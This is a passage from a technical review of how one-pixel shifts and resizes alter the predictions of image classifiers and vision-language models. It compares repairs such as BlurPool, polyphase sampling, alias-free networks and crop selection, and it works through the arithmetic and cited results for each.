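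Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 21 vision-language models on larger displacements in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, placing objects at many positions. The models recognised objects near the edges more accurately than objects in the centre, the opposite of what we would expect given that photographers tend to centre their subjects.

### When one extra pixel changes the token layout

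Many recent vision-language models choose the internal image size, the number of tokens or the division into tiles according to the picture's dimensions, rather than resizing every picture to the same square. These choices change in jumps because a model can only use a whole number of tokens.

Suppose a model uses tokens 32 pixels wide and resizes each picture to the nearest multiple of 32 pixels in width. It shrinks a picture 1,007 pixels wide to 992 pixels, or 31 columns of tokens, but enlarges one 1,008 pixels wide to 1,024 pixels, or 32 columns. One extra pixel in the original makes everything in the resized picture about 3% wider and moves nearly every token boundary relative to the scene.

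*Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, a September 2026 study by Dingyang Lin and colleagues, measures the effect of such jumps. For each source picture and question, Lin and colleagues made two pairs of pictures. In both pairs, the pictures differed by one pixel in height or width. The "crossing" pair lay on either side of a boundary where the layout changes, and the control pair lay nearby and kept the same layout. With *s* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their measures are:

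Flip rate = *E |s(I′) − s(I)|*

Excess = *flip rate of crossing pairs − flip rate of control pairs*

The flip rate counts only switches between right and wrong answers, not changes from one wrong answer to another. Across seven open models and four sets of questions, the average excess was 5.59 percentage points. It was highest for scanned documents (7.32 points) and text in photographs (6.62), and lower for charts (4.59) and general questions (3.84). This order is plausible, since small print has the most fine detail to lose.

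The excess was positive in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set and zero in the other. In 19 of them, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. InternVL3-8B has by far the largest average, 10.47 points, but it is based on only 22 to 95 pictures per question set, and none of the model's four results is clearly different from zero. The average over the other six models is 4.8 points. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL had a larger excess (5.18 points) than the 8-billion-parameter version (3.76 points).

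A crossing resize changes both the pixels and the layout. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues ran both pictures of each crossing pair under both layouts in four of the models. This let them change the layout while keeping the picture fixed, and the reverse. In all four models, changing the layout caused more flips than changing the picture, by 3.56 to 7.93 points.

This is strong evidence that the extra pixel causes most of the harm indirectly, by triggering a different layout, but it doesn't show which part of the layout is responsible. Lin and colleagues define the layout to include the picture's internal size as well as the tiles and the token grid, so the fixed-picture test may also change how much the model enlarges or shrinks the scene.

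Using the same layout for both pictures reduced the disagreement, whether that layout had more tokens or fewer, but it didn't always improve accuracy. The layout with more tokens or tiles raised MiniCPM-V-4.5's accuracy by 3.03 points but used 37.6% more tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B became very slightly less accurate with either layout.

### Readable text and wrong answers

Lin and colleagues then examined 300 errors that they could correct by changing only the layout. They kept the visual tokens that had led to the wrong answer and asked the model to transcribe the relevant part of the picture, describing the field or its location where necessary. In 178 cases (59.3%), the model transcribed the correct answer in full, so the information had reached the language model, which had failed to use it for the original question.

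In one example, a picture shows the name "LOPEZ" with the number 24 below it. A one-pixel difference in height made MiniCPM-V-4.5 divide the picture into two tiles instead of four, and its answer changed from 24 to 1. When Lin and colleagues directed the model to the right place, it transcribed the 24 from the same tokens. It answered the original question correctly when that transcription was added to the question.

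They looked for the mechanism in another of the models, LLaVA-NeXT, by blocking the language model from using the tokens that covered the answer. If the response depends on those tokens, blocking them should change it. The table gives the share of responses that changed or lost the correct transcription, minus the effect of blocking an equal number of other tokens.

| Layout | Original question | Guided transcription |
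|---|---|---|
| The one that gave the correct answer | 82.1% | 71.8% |
| The one that gave the wrong answer | 38.5% | 74.4% |

Under the layout that caused the error, the model's answer to the original question depended much less on the relevant part of the image. Guided transcription depended on that part about equally under both layouts. This result comes from one model, so the mechanism may differ in others.

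Guidance also helped the models answer the original question. Asking them to check their answers corrected 18.5% of the 178 errors with readable text. Adding hints about the relevant field or location brought the total to 36.5%, and having the models transcribe or describe the picture before answering brought it to 82.6%. Reaching 97.2% required human annotations or known correct values to select the useful parts of the models' transcriptions.

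These percentages are cumulative, so an error counts as corrected if any of the methods worked. A user who didn't already know that an answer was wrong couldn't expect the same success. The 97.2% excludes the 122 errors where guided reading failed, so all the methods together corrected 57.7% of the 300.

*ResVision* (2026) reports a similar result for rows of 6 to 20 repeated objects placed across ten neighbouring tokens, each 32 pixels wide. A linear readout of the encoder's tokens gave the correct number every time, so the encoder had preserved the count. The counting failed later, in the language model, which was correct in at least 93.3% of cases with fewer than ten objects but in none of the tested cases with more objects than tokens.

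The encoder can also cause errors. *Grid2Matrix* (2026), a test in which models transcribe coloured grids, found fixed blind spots in the encoders. Performance generally peaked at sizes that lined up with the patches, with an exception at 64 by 64.

### Tests of newer models

Like Lin and colleagues, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested only open models. In *VLM-RobustBench*, they tested 11 models on images altered in 49 ways. Mild spatial changes often lowered accuracy more than severe changes in colour or brightness. On one set of questions, the mildest level of "glass blur", which scrambles pixels within small neighbourhoods, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for severe darkening.

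Larger models were not consistently more robust. The most harmful mild alteration lowered accuracy by 7.0 points for the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters, 8.3 points for the one with 8 billion and 6.1 points for the one with 30 billion. These results fit the evidence on shifts and resizing, but blurring and stretching, unlike a whole-pixel shift, also destroy detail.

For proprietary models released in 2026, the closest evidence concerns changes in exposure rather than position. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) brightened or darkened photographs and diagrams from physics questions by about half a stop (one stop doubles or halves the light). They tried 15 versions of each picture.

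| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

More accurate models changed their answers less often, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed theirs at very different rates despite similar accuracy. Some of the instability may come from randomness in how the models answer rather than from the image. Jung and colleagues say they removed this randomness for the two open models, but don't say whether they did for the two proprietary ones. With 15 attempts per question, even occasional random variation would add to the measured instability.

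Several models changed their answers on some of the same questions. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer on 31 of the 41 questions where GPT-5.5 did. Random variation alone would be unlikely to produce that much overlap, so the altered exposure probably caused at least some of GPT-5.5's changes. These studies did not measure how often a one-pixel shift would change the answers of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

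## Repairs to the network and to the way it is used

Since 2019, researchers have proposed several ways to stop small shifts from changing a classifier's answer. Most redesign the layers that shrink the feature maps, so developers have to retrain the network. One changes which part of the picture the network receives, without modifying the network itself. The strongest guarantees cover only cyclic shifts, which are rare in ordinary photographs.

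### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's BlurPool puts a blur between the two steps of a pooling layer. The network takes the maximum at every position, replaces each result with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and only then keeps every second value. With the weights 1 2 1 (divided by four), the row that showed the fault in max pooling now gives:

| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one pixel |
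|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Maximum at every position | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
| After blurring | 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 | 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 |
| Every second value | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

Without the blur, the one-pixel shift raised the average from 0.5 to 1. With it, the average is 0.75 before and after the shift, which is also the average of the full row of maxima. The shift still changes the individual values, so a later ReLU can make the averages differ again.

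Zhang changed strided convolutions in the same way, so that the network applies the filter and the ReLU at every position, then blurs and subsamples the result. Zhang left the first strided convolution of ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet-v2 unchanged because running it at full resolution would take too much computation.

These are the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, where consistency compares two random crop shifts of the same photograph:

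| Blur weights | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.16% | 89.20% |
| 1 1 | 76.81% | 89.96% |
| 1 2 1 | 76.83% | 90.91% |
| 1 4 6 4 1 | 77.04% | 91.31% |

The widest blur removes about a fifth of the disagreements. Doubling the number of layers, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, raises consistency by only 0.6 points. All nine ImageNet networks Zhang tested became more consistent and more accurate with each of the three blurs. The gain in accuracy is surprising, since blurring discards information. Zhang attributes it to regularisation, meaning the blur keeps the network from fitting accidental details of the training pictures.

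Stronger blurs can reduce accuracy. For a VGG network trained on shifted CIFAR-10 pictures, a blur with seven weights raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8% but lowered accuracy on shifted pictures from 93.8% to 93.2%. When Zhang let training adjust the weights of the five-weight blur, accuracy held steady but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. This fits the argument that the usual training loss doesn't reward consistency.

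BlurPool adds little running time, about 12% for the seven-weight version in the small VGG network. But Azulay and Weiss found its benefit relatively small when they ran their own tests on the five-weight ImageNet networks. A one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time for embedded photographs of an unfamiliar size and 20% of the time for ordinary crops that looked unlike the training pictures.

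### Letting the picture choose the grid

A layer with a stride of two keeps either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered values in each row. An ordinary network always keeps the same positions, so after a one-pixel shift it keeps the values it would otherwise have discarded.

Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive polyphase sampling makes the choice depend on the values themselves. The network adds up the squares in each set and keeps the set with the larger total. For example:

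| | Original row | Row shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Full row | 0 3 1 2 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 3 1 2 0 1 0 |
| First, third, fifth and seventh values | 0 1 0 0 (squares: 1) | 0 3 2 1 (squares: 14) |
| Second, fourth, sixth and eighth values | 3 2 1 0 (squares: 14) | 0 1 0 0 (squares: 1) |
| Ordinary subsampling keeps | 0 1 0 0 | 0 3 2 1 |
| Polyphase sampling keeps | 3 2 1 0 | 0 3 2 1 |

A one-pixel shift changes the sum of the kept values from 1 to 6 under ordinary subsampling but leaves it at 6 under polyphase sampling. Polyphase sampling keeps the same numbers before and after the shift, only one place apart, so the outputs of a ReLU also match apart from that displacement. This is an advantage over blurring, which makes the two outputs similar but not equal.

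A stride of two allows four sampling grids in an image. For each grid, the network adds up the squared values across all its feature maps, then samples every map on the grid with the largest sum. The shortcut connections in ResNets, which carry values around some of the layers, must use the same grid. With wrap-around padding and global average pooling, the whole network is then invariant to cyclic shifts for any image, even before training.

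Chaman and Dokmanić trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet without shifted copies of the images and tested it with cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels. Polyphase sampling raised consistency from 80.39% to 100%, while the five-weight blur alone reached 87.88%. Polyphase sampling also raised accuracy from 64.88% to 67.05%, but much of that gain may come from compensating for the missing augmentation. When they trained on shifted copies of CIFAR-10 images, polyphase sampling combined with a slight blur raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.28 points and lowered ResNet-50's by 0.38 points.

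The guarantee can fail when two grids have equal totals, because the choice between them is then arbitrary. This affected 10 of the 50,000 ImageNet test pictures in the version with the widest blur. The guarantee can also fail for maps with an odd number of columns. The row *a b c d e* splits into *a c e* and *b d*, but after a cyclic shift, *e a b c d* splits into *e b d* and *a c*, neither of which matches an old set. On CIFAR-10 pictures trimmed to 30 pixels, which produce odd-sized maps inside the network, consistency was 98.13%.

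Crop shifts do more damage. Chaman and Dokmanić padded the CIFAR-10 images with three pixels of zeros on every side, took random 32-pixel crops, and used ordinary zero padding in the networks. Polyphase sampling raised ResNet-18's consistency from 90.81% to only 95.12%, practically the same as the five-weight blur. Adding that blur to polyphase sampling raised consistency to 96.25%.

Polyphase sampling protects little against fractional shifts, because interpolation computes new values on every grid and none of the grids matches an old one. When Michaeli and colleagues tested it in a ConvNeXt-T, the network's label stayed the same under 99.998% of whole-pixel cyclic shifts but only 93.2% of half-pixel shifts, compared with 92.0% of half-pixel shifts for the ordinary network. Under the worst shift of a pixel or less, its accuracy was 76.31%, lower than the ordinary network's 77.82%. This is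 probably because a slight change in the values can switch the network from one grid to another, which changes the output more than the shift itself would.

Later versions learn the rule for choosing a grid during training. Shifman and Weiss list a ResNet-18 with learnable polyphase sampling at 69.11% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.6% for one with the original rule, both with 100% consistency under cyclic shifts. The network still chooses among the same grids, so learning the rule adds no guarantee for fractional or crop shifts.

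Gaussian-Hermite sampling, a 2026 method from Singh and colleagues, shrinks a feature map using the position of its largest value as a reference point. It represents the map as a weighted sum of smooth, wavy patterns centred on that point, then builds a smaller map from the weights. Because the method measures every position from the largest value, a cyclic shift leaves the smaller map unchanged. The patterns also fade with distance from their centre, which smooths away fine detail.

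On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with Gaussian-Hermite sampling had 100% consistency and 95.54% accuracy, compared with 94.48% accuracy for polyphase sampling. Nearly all the CIFAR-10 figures that Singh and colleagues give for the older methods match those Chaman and Dokmanić published, so the networks were probably not trained side by side, and the one-point lead is weak evidence that Gaussian-Hermite sampling is more accurate. In a timing test, Gaussian-Hermite sampling took 2.71 milliseconds, polyphase sampling 2.56 and plain max pooling 0.27. Singh and colleagues say the main limitation is the computation required for large feature maps, and they report no ImageNet results.

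Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tried a simpler repair. They added global average pooling to VGG networks, which made the networks far less sensitive to position. The regular bands of lower accuracy remained, because averaging can't undo the distortion from the earlier strided layers.

### Why a non-linear function needs upsampling

Polyphase sampling avoids the problem with ReLU by giving it the same values before and after a whole-pixel shift. Alias-free networks change how they apply non-linear functions so that they also handle fractional shifts correctly.

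The difficulty is that non-linear functions create faster waves. Cubing a wave, for instance, produces a second wave three times as fast:

*cos³ x = (3 cos x + cos 3x) / 4*

If the feature map has too few samples to represent the new wave, aliasing turns it into a slower one. As a result, sums of higher powers of its values can depend on a one-pixel shift even after ideal low-pass filtering and a stride of two, contrary to Chaman and Dokmanić's theorem.

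A single wave shows how the theorem fails for cubes. A wave that completes one cycle every six pixels is slow enough for a stride of two. Subsampling leaves three values per cycle, *cos(2πn/3 + φ)*, where *φ* depends on the wave's position. Moving the picture by one pixel changes *φ* by 60 degrees.

| *φ* | Three kept values | Their cubes | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, −0.125, −0.125 | 0.75 |
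| 60° | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 0.125, −1, 0.125 | −0.75 |

In general, the sum over one cycle is *¾ cos 3φ*. The tripled wave, *cos(2πn + 3φ)*, completes exactly one cycle between samples, so every sample has the same value. The published proof does not account for this, because it describes a one-pixel shift with a formula that holds only for waves the grid can represent, then applies the formula to combinations of waves that are too fast for the grid. For squares, the combinations stay within the grid's limit, so the theorem is correct.

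Upsampling before cubing solves the problem. With twice as many samples, the wave becomes *cos(πn/3 + φ)*, and the triple-frequency wave alternates in sign from one sample to the next, so its values cancel instead of adding up. A low-pass filter removes it, and the network can then safely return to the original number of samples. This leaves *¾ cos(2πn/3 + φ)*, whose sum is zero for every *φ*.

Michaeli and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivariant to fractional shifts for any polynomial activation. A polynomial of degree *d* needs *(d + 1)/2* times as many samples, so a cubic needs twice as many. ReLU needs infinitely many, because the sharp corner where it cuts off a wave adds frequencies with no upper limit. GELU, the smoother function that ConvNeXt uses, also needs infinitely many.

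### The alias-free convolutional network

Michaeli and colleagues therefore built their 2023 network by replacing every GELU in a ConvNeXt-T with a quadratic polynomial whose coefficients the network learns. They made the other changes one at a time, and the table shows the ImageNet results after each. Both consistency measures use random cyclic shifts.

| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels |
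|---|---|---|---|
| None (wrap-around padding only) | 82.12% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| Polynomials instead of GELU | 81.77% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Ideal low-pass filter before subsampling | 78.99% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Extra non-linear function before the first subsampling | 81.51% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Normalisation by one scale per layer instead of one per pixel | 80.66% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Upsampling around the non-linear functions | 81.04% | 100% | 100% |

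ConvNeXt subsamples the photograph before applying any non-linear function. Adding a low-pass filter at that point is equivalent to blurring the photograph, which explains the loss of three points in the third row. The extra non-linear function lets the network use fine detail before the filter removes it.

The last two rows also help explain the limits of BlurPool. Even with an ideal filter before every subsampling step, shifts still changed 3% of the labels until Michaeli and colleagues added upsampling around the non-linear functions.

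The finished network's guarantee covers every cyclic shift, including fractional ones, as long as ideal interpolation produces them. Accuracy falls by 1.08 points. Training took 418 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 84 for the ordinary network, and classifying a picture took 9.16 milliseconds instead of 1.39. Michaeli and colleagues expect that better-optimised software could close much of the gap in training time.

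The guarantee does not cover crop shifts, because no design can ensure the same answer when new content enters the picture. In Shifman and Weiss's test, the alias-free network still handled them much better than the ordinary ConvNeXt-T. The worst one-pixel crop shift changed the alias-free network's label for 2.7% of pictures, compared with 10.2% for the ordinary network. It changed the nearest neighbour for 10.2% of pictures, compared with 40.8%. The alias-free network was 3.4 percentage points less accurate on the same pictures.

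This lower accuracy can cancel the benefit when shifts are very small. Michaeli and colleagues counted the photographs that each network classified correctly under every permitted crop shift. Their network scored highest only when the maximum shift was at least two pixels. With shifts of up to ten pixels, it led the ordinary network by 2.9 points and the one with polyphase sampling by 2 points.

### The alias-free transformer

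Michaeli and Soudry built their alias-free transformer from XCiT, whose cross-covariance attention compares features instead of positions:

*XCA = V softmax(KᵀQ / τ)*

Here *τ* is a learned number that controls how strongly softmax concentrates weight on the highest scores. The network first scales each column of *K* and *Q* to unit length. Each column of *K*, *Q* and *V* holds one feature's values at all positions, so each score in *KᵀQ* is the sum of the products of two features' values at each position.

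Suppose a key feature has the values 1 2 0 0 and a query feature 3 1 0 0. Their score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. If the picture moves by one token, the features become 0 1 2 0 and 0 3 1 0, and the score is still 5. Softmax therefore produces the same weights for mixing the columns of *V* before and after the shift, so the output moves along with the input.

The argument extends to fractional shifts if the features contain no aliasing. The sum of a feature's squared values then doesn't depend on the shift. The product of two values *a* and *b* equals *((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4*, so sums of products don't depend on the shift either. Michaeli and Soudry prove the same result by showing that the shift's effects on the two features' waves cancel.

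The other parts of XCiT still needed repairs. Michaeli and Soudry removed the position codes, used wrap-around padding, and added low-pass filters to the strided convolutions that make the tokens. They put upsampling around each GELU but did not replace the GELU with a polynomial, because that lowered XCiT-Nano's accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. The network is therefore only approximately invariant.

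| Version of XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Accuracy, worst half-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version cuts the share of labels that change under half-pixel shifts from 10.2% to 0.6%, and lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. In a separate test on XCiT-Nano, removing the position codes raised accuracy by 0.3 points, perhaps because the network's convolutions already provide enough information about spatial arrangement.

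The alias-free model also did better than the other transformers Michaeli and Soudry tested under crop shifts and bilinear shifts, which it was not built to handle. Its main drawback is that training took seven times as long. They attribute this to the upsampling and downsampling, which rely on Fourier transforms that run slowly on current graphics processors.

### Choosing the crop

Shifman and Weiss leave the classifier unchanged. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, scores every possible crop of a picture and passes the highest-scoring one to the classifier. If a shifted copy of the picture still contains that crop, and it still scores highest, the classifier receives exactly the same pixels.

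The score must depend only on the pixels inside the crop, but it doesn't need to show where the object is. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed filter of random numbers, adds up the products, and takes the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Another uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to a region that stands out from its surroundings. In both versions, the chosen crop must also score higher than its eight neighbours and can't lie at the edge of the range.

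Suppose the crops of a one-dimensional scene have the scores 4 7 2 9 3 5, and a picture is wide enough to contain five of them. The first picture contains 4 7 2 9 3 and a shifted one contains 7 2 9 3 5. In both, the crop that scores 9 is selected. If the second score were 10 instead of 7, that crop would be selected in the first picture, but it couldn't be selected in the shifted one, because it would be at the edge.

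Counting positions gives a bound on how often the choice can change. (The count ignores the rule about edges, which makes little difference.) Let the picture be *n* pixels wide and the crop *k* pixels, so that the crop fits at *n − k + 1* positions in each direction. An opponent may shift the picture by up to *Δ* pixels either way. Taken together, the shifted pictures contain crops at *n − k + 1 + 2Δ* positions in each direction, but only *n − k + 1 − 2Δ* of these appear in every picture. If the highest-scoring crop of all is among the shared ones, every shifted picture selects it. If it is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability of this in two dimensions is:

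*((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²*

A 256-pixel picture with a 150-pixel crop and one-pixel shifts has 107 positions in each direction, and the probability is (105/109)², or about 93%. Labels should survive more often than this, because a classifier often gives two different crops the same label. But 93% is an average for scores that behave as if random, so it doesn't guarantee the answer for any particular photograph.

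Smaller crops leave more room and raise the bound, but they also discard more of the scene. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy compared with standard practice when using the usual 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel picture. For that crop, the formula gives a bound of only (31/35)², or 78%, which is below the share of labels that ordinary networks already keep under the worst one-pixel shift.

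The main tests used 140-pixel crops from 224-pixel pictures, for which the bound is 91%. The table gives the results alongside the random score.

| Classifier | Accuracy, before and after | Label changed by worst one-pixel shift, before and after | Neighbour changed by worst one-pixel shift, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29% → 73.31% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 40.8% → 6.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% → 78.10% | 5.7% → 1.7% | 34.4% → 5.5% |
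| OpenCLIP | 69.33% → 67.77% | 14.6% → 2.1% | 43.0% → 4.9% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% → 82.66% | 6.6% → 1.3% | 37.6% → 5.3% |

All four classifiers become much more stable but lose some accuracy, about 1.5 points for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP and about 5 for the two ConvNeXt models. Shifman and Weiss's abstract mentions only a 1% drop, which is close to the DINOv2 result but much too low for ConvNeXt.

The benefit shrinks as shifts get larger. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the bound falls to 42%. The worst such shift changed DINOv2's label for 10.1% of pictures with crop selection and 15.8% without it. For ConvNeXt-L, it changed the label for 13.8% with crop selection and 14.4% without. The method also handles only whole-pixel shifts. Shifman and Weiss suggest that upsampling the picture before scoring could extend it to fractional shifts, but they leave this for later work.

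Crop selection can also guarantee that whole-pixel cyclic shifts don't change the prediction if the crops may wrap around the edges, because a picture and its shifted copy then contain the same set of crops. With this method and the Mexican hat score, DINOv2 reached 83.93% accuracy, compared with 84.1% without the method. However, some of the selected crops join the top of the scene to the bottom.

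### Averaging over several shifts

A more direct approach is to run the classifier on several shifted copies of the picture and average its probabilities. An average over every cyclic shift is exactly invariant, because shifting the picture only changes the order of the copies. For the 32-by-32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10, this takes 1,024 times the computation of a single run, according to Zhang.

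Averaging over fewer shifts gives weaker protection, which we can calculate for crop shifts. Suppose a program averages the probability of "kuvasz" over *m* neighbouring horizontal positions. When the whole set moves by one pixel, one crop leaves, another enters, and *m − 1* remain. The average changes by

*(p(new crop) − p(old crop)) / m*

and so by at most *1/m*. With eight positions, no one-pixel shift can change the probability by more than 0.125, however erratic the classifier is. To get the same protection both horizontally and vertically, the program needs an 8-by-8 block of positions and 64 runs of the network.

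The label can still change if two classes are close, because one can lose 0.125 while the other gains 0.125, which is enough to reverse a lead of up to 0.25. In practice the changes should usually be much smaller, since scores rarely go from one extreme to the other between neighbouring crops.

Zhang doesn't test how consistent labels become when the average covers only a few shifts. Ercan's four-position average for DINOv3 slightly improved accuracy in labelling street scenes, but the experiment didn't measure how stable the labels were.

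### Small changes in size

None of these guarantees covers a picture resized by one pixel. The best direct evidence is Zhang's test of BlurPool on ImageNet-P, whose sequences change a photograph slightly from frame to frame. The table shows how often ResNet50's prediction changed between neighbouring frames.

| Sequence | Ordinary ResNet50 | With five-weight blur |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4.86% | 3.78% |
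| Rotation | 6.79% | 5.67% |
| Scaling | 11.32% | 9.45% |

The blur removes 22% of the changes under translation and 17% under scaling. These reductions are consistent with aliasing being a cause of both kinds of change, but most of the changes under scaling remain.

Alias-free networks might do better on small resizes, because these move each region of the picture by a fraction of a pixel. But the proofs for these networks don't cover resizing, since they assume that the whole picture moves by the same amount, and in a resize the fraction differs from region to region. Michaeli and Soudry didn't test resizing.

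Selecting crops with the random score is probably a poor choice for resized images. Resizing slightly changes nearly every pixel value, and because the score is a remainder, a slight change can turn a high score into a low one. The Mexican hat score should be steadier because it responds to large, smooth regions.

Vision-language models need a different repair, such as keeping the token layout fixed, as Lin and colleagues did.

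### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Guarantee | Retraining | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurPool | None | Yes | Up to 12% more running time in a small VGG |
| Polyphase sampling | Whole-pixel cyclic shifts, except for ties and odd-sized maps | Yes | 46% more running time in ResNet-18 |
| Gaussian-Hermite sampling | Whole-pixel cyclic shifts | Yes | About ten times the time of max pooling |
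| Alias-free convolutional network | Whole-pixel and fractional cyclic shifts | Yes | Five times the training time, 6.6 times the running time, 1.1 points of accuracy |
| Alias-free transformer | None, but over 99% consistency for both kinds of cyclic shift in the small model | Yes | Seven times the training time |
| Crop selection | A minimum probability for small whole-pixel crop shifts | No | 1.5 to 5.5 points of accuracy |
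| Averaging over every cyclic shift | Whole-pixel cyclic shifts | No | 1,024 runs for a 32-pixel picture |

The alias-free convolutional network and crop selection on an ordinary ConvNeXt-T start from the same design, which makes them the closest comparison for crop shifts. On Shifman and Weiss's pictures, the alias-free network was 74.9% accurate, and crop selection with the random score was 73.3% accurate. The worst one-pixel shift changed about 2.5% of labels with either method, but crop selection kept the same nearest neighbour more often. Shifts of up to nine pixels changed the label for 12.3% of pictures with the alias-free network and 17.4% with crop selection.

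Crop selection therefore suits a developer who has a large pretrained model, lacks the resources to train another, and expects only tiny shifts. It works best with DINOv2, which loses little accuracy when part of the scene is cropped out. An alias-free network makes more sense if the shifts are larger or fractional and the developer has enough computing power.

Polyphase sampling takes much less computation to train and run, but its full guarantee holds only for images that shift cyclically by whole pixels. BlurPool has the weakest guarantee, yet it was the only one of these repairs to improve accuracy on every ImageNet network in its tests. It also adds so little computation that a developer who is already training a convolutional network has little reason to leave it out.

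### Shift invariance and adversarial noise

Protecting a network against shifts could make it easier to fool in other ways. Michaeli and colleagues cite *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that focusing on cyclic shifts may leave networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

This can happen with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If it is invariant to every cyclic shift, it must give all pixels the same weight, so it can use only the picture's total brightness. Suppose it has to separate a grey picture with one white pixel from one with one black pixel. With grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1, the totals are 1 and −1.

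In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, an attacker can reverse an invariant classifier's answer by darkening each of the 50,176 pixels by slightly more than 1/50,176, which nobody could see. If the special pixel is always in the same place, a classifier without invariance can use that pixel alone. The attacker must then change it by at least 1, which turns white into grey. The invisible change is 224 times smaller, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes.

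Deep networks can use far more than total brightness, so the example proves only that the conflict is possible. Zhang's results with random noise suggest the opposite, since BlurPool with the five-weight blur lowered ResNet50's error on pictures with added Gaussian noise from 68.7% to 64.3%. But random noise is much less harmful than noise an attacker computes for a particular picture, and BlurPool doesn't make a network exactly invariant. The alias-free convolutional network is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, but its guarantee covers only an attacker who can move the picture, not one who can also add noise.

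## What the findings mean for vision systems in use

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs, gets 840 right, and labels them again after each is shifted by one pixel. Eight right answers become wrong, eight wrong answers become right, and eight more change from one wrong label to another. Accuracy is 84% both times, although 24 labels have changed.

For some purposes only the total matters. An archive estimating what share of its photographs show dogs will get nearly the same figure if a few labels change in each direction. Individual label changes matter when someone acts on each answer, compares two pictures of the same scene, or has to reproduce an old decision.

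An average score can stay the same even when individual predictions change. *Structured Spectral Graph Representation Learning for Multi-label Abnormality Analysis* (2025) reports tests of several classifiers that look for abnormalities in CT scans. Shifting the scans by up to 30 slices along the body didn't change any classifier's macro-F1, a score that combines missed and false findings and is averaged over the abnormalities. This is good evidence that average performance is stable, but it doesn't show whether each patient's findings stayed the same.

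### Submitting the same picture twice

In Shifman and Weiss's test, DINOv2 kept its label under 97.6% of random one-pixel crop shifts. If people submitted a million similar pictures again, each with a one-pixel different crop, the expected number of different labels would be:

*1,000,000 × (1 − 0.976) = 24,000*

This assumes the million pictures resemble the test sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the main object in full view. A sample of that size also has a margin of error of up to about one percentage point, or 10,000 pictures either way. Unusual subjects would probably produce more changes.

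The calculation also assumes that the picture moves by one pixel after it has been resized for the network. If software shrinks a photograph's shorter side from 3,000 pixels to 256, moving the crop by one pixel in the original moves the network's input by less than a tenth of a pixel.

An auditor who repeated 10,000 decisions under the same conditions would find that about 240 labels had changed, even if nobody had altered the model or the records. Keeping the original photographs may not prevent this, because another version of the resizing software can produce different pixels. The auditor needs the exact numbers fed to the network, or the same software to recreate them.

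Image search is more sensitive to these changes. DINOv2 found the same nearest neighbour 84.77% of the time, so if a million searches were repeated with altered images at that rate, about 152,000 would return a different best match. A collection larger than the 1,300 pictures in that test could contain more near ties. A different best match matters less if the user sees the top ten results instead of one.

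Decisions at a confidence threshold can change even when the label doesn't. Suppose a website publishes a photograph automatically if the probability of "safe" is at least 0.90. A fall from 0.91 to 0.89 sends the photograph to a human reviewer, although "safe" is still the top label. If pictures are spread evenly near the threshold and the size of the change doesn't depend on the starting probability, then:

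*Share crossing the threshold ≈ density of pictures at the threshold × mean absolute change*

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.90, each hundredth of probability near it contains 0.5% of the pictures, and the mean absolute change in probability is 0.04. About 2% of the pictures then cross the threshold. The operator can reduce this share by choosing a threshold where few pictures lie.

### Video frames and object detectors

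Neighboring video frames differ in small, natural ways. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) compared one frame from each of 3,139 videos with up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four trained reviewers removed frames with wrong labels or visible differences in motion, background or blur. A typical set contained 20 frames similar to the chosen frame.

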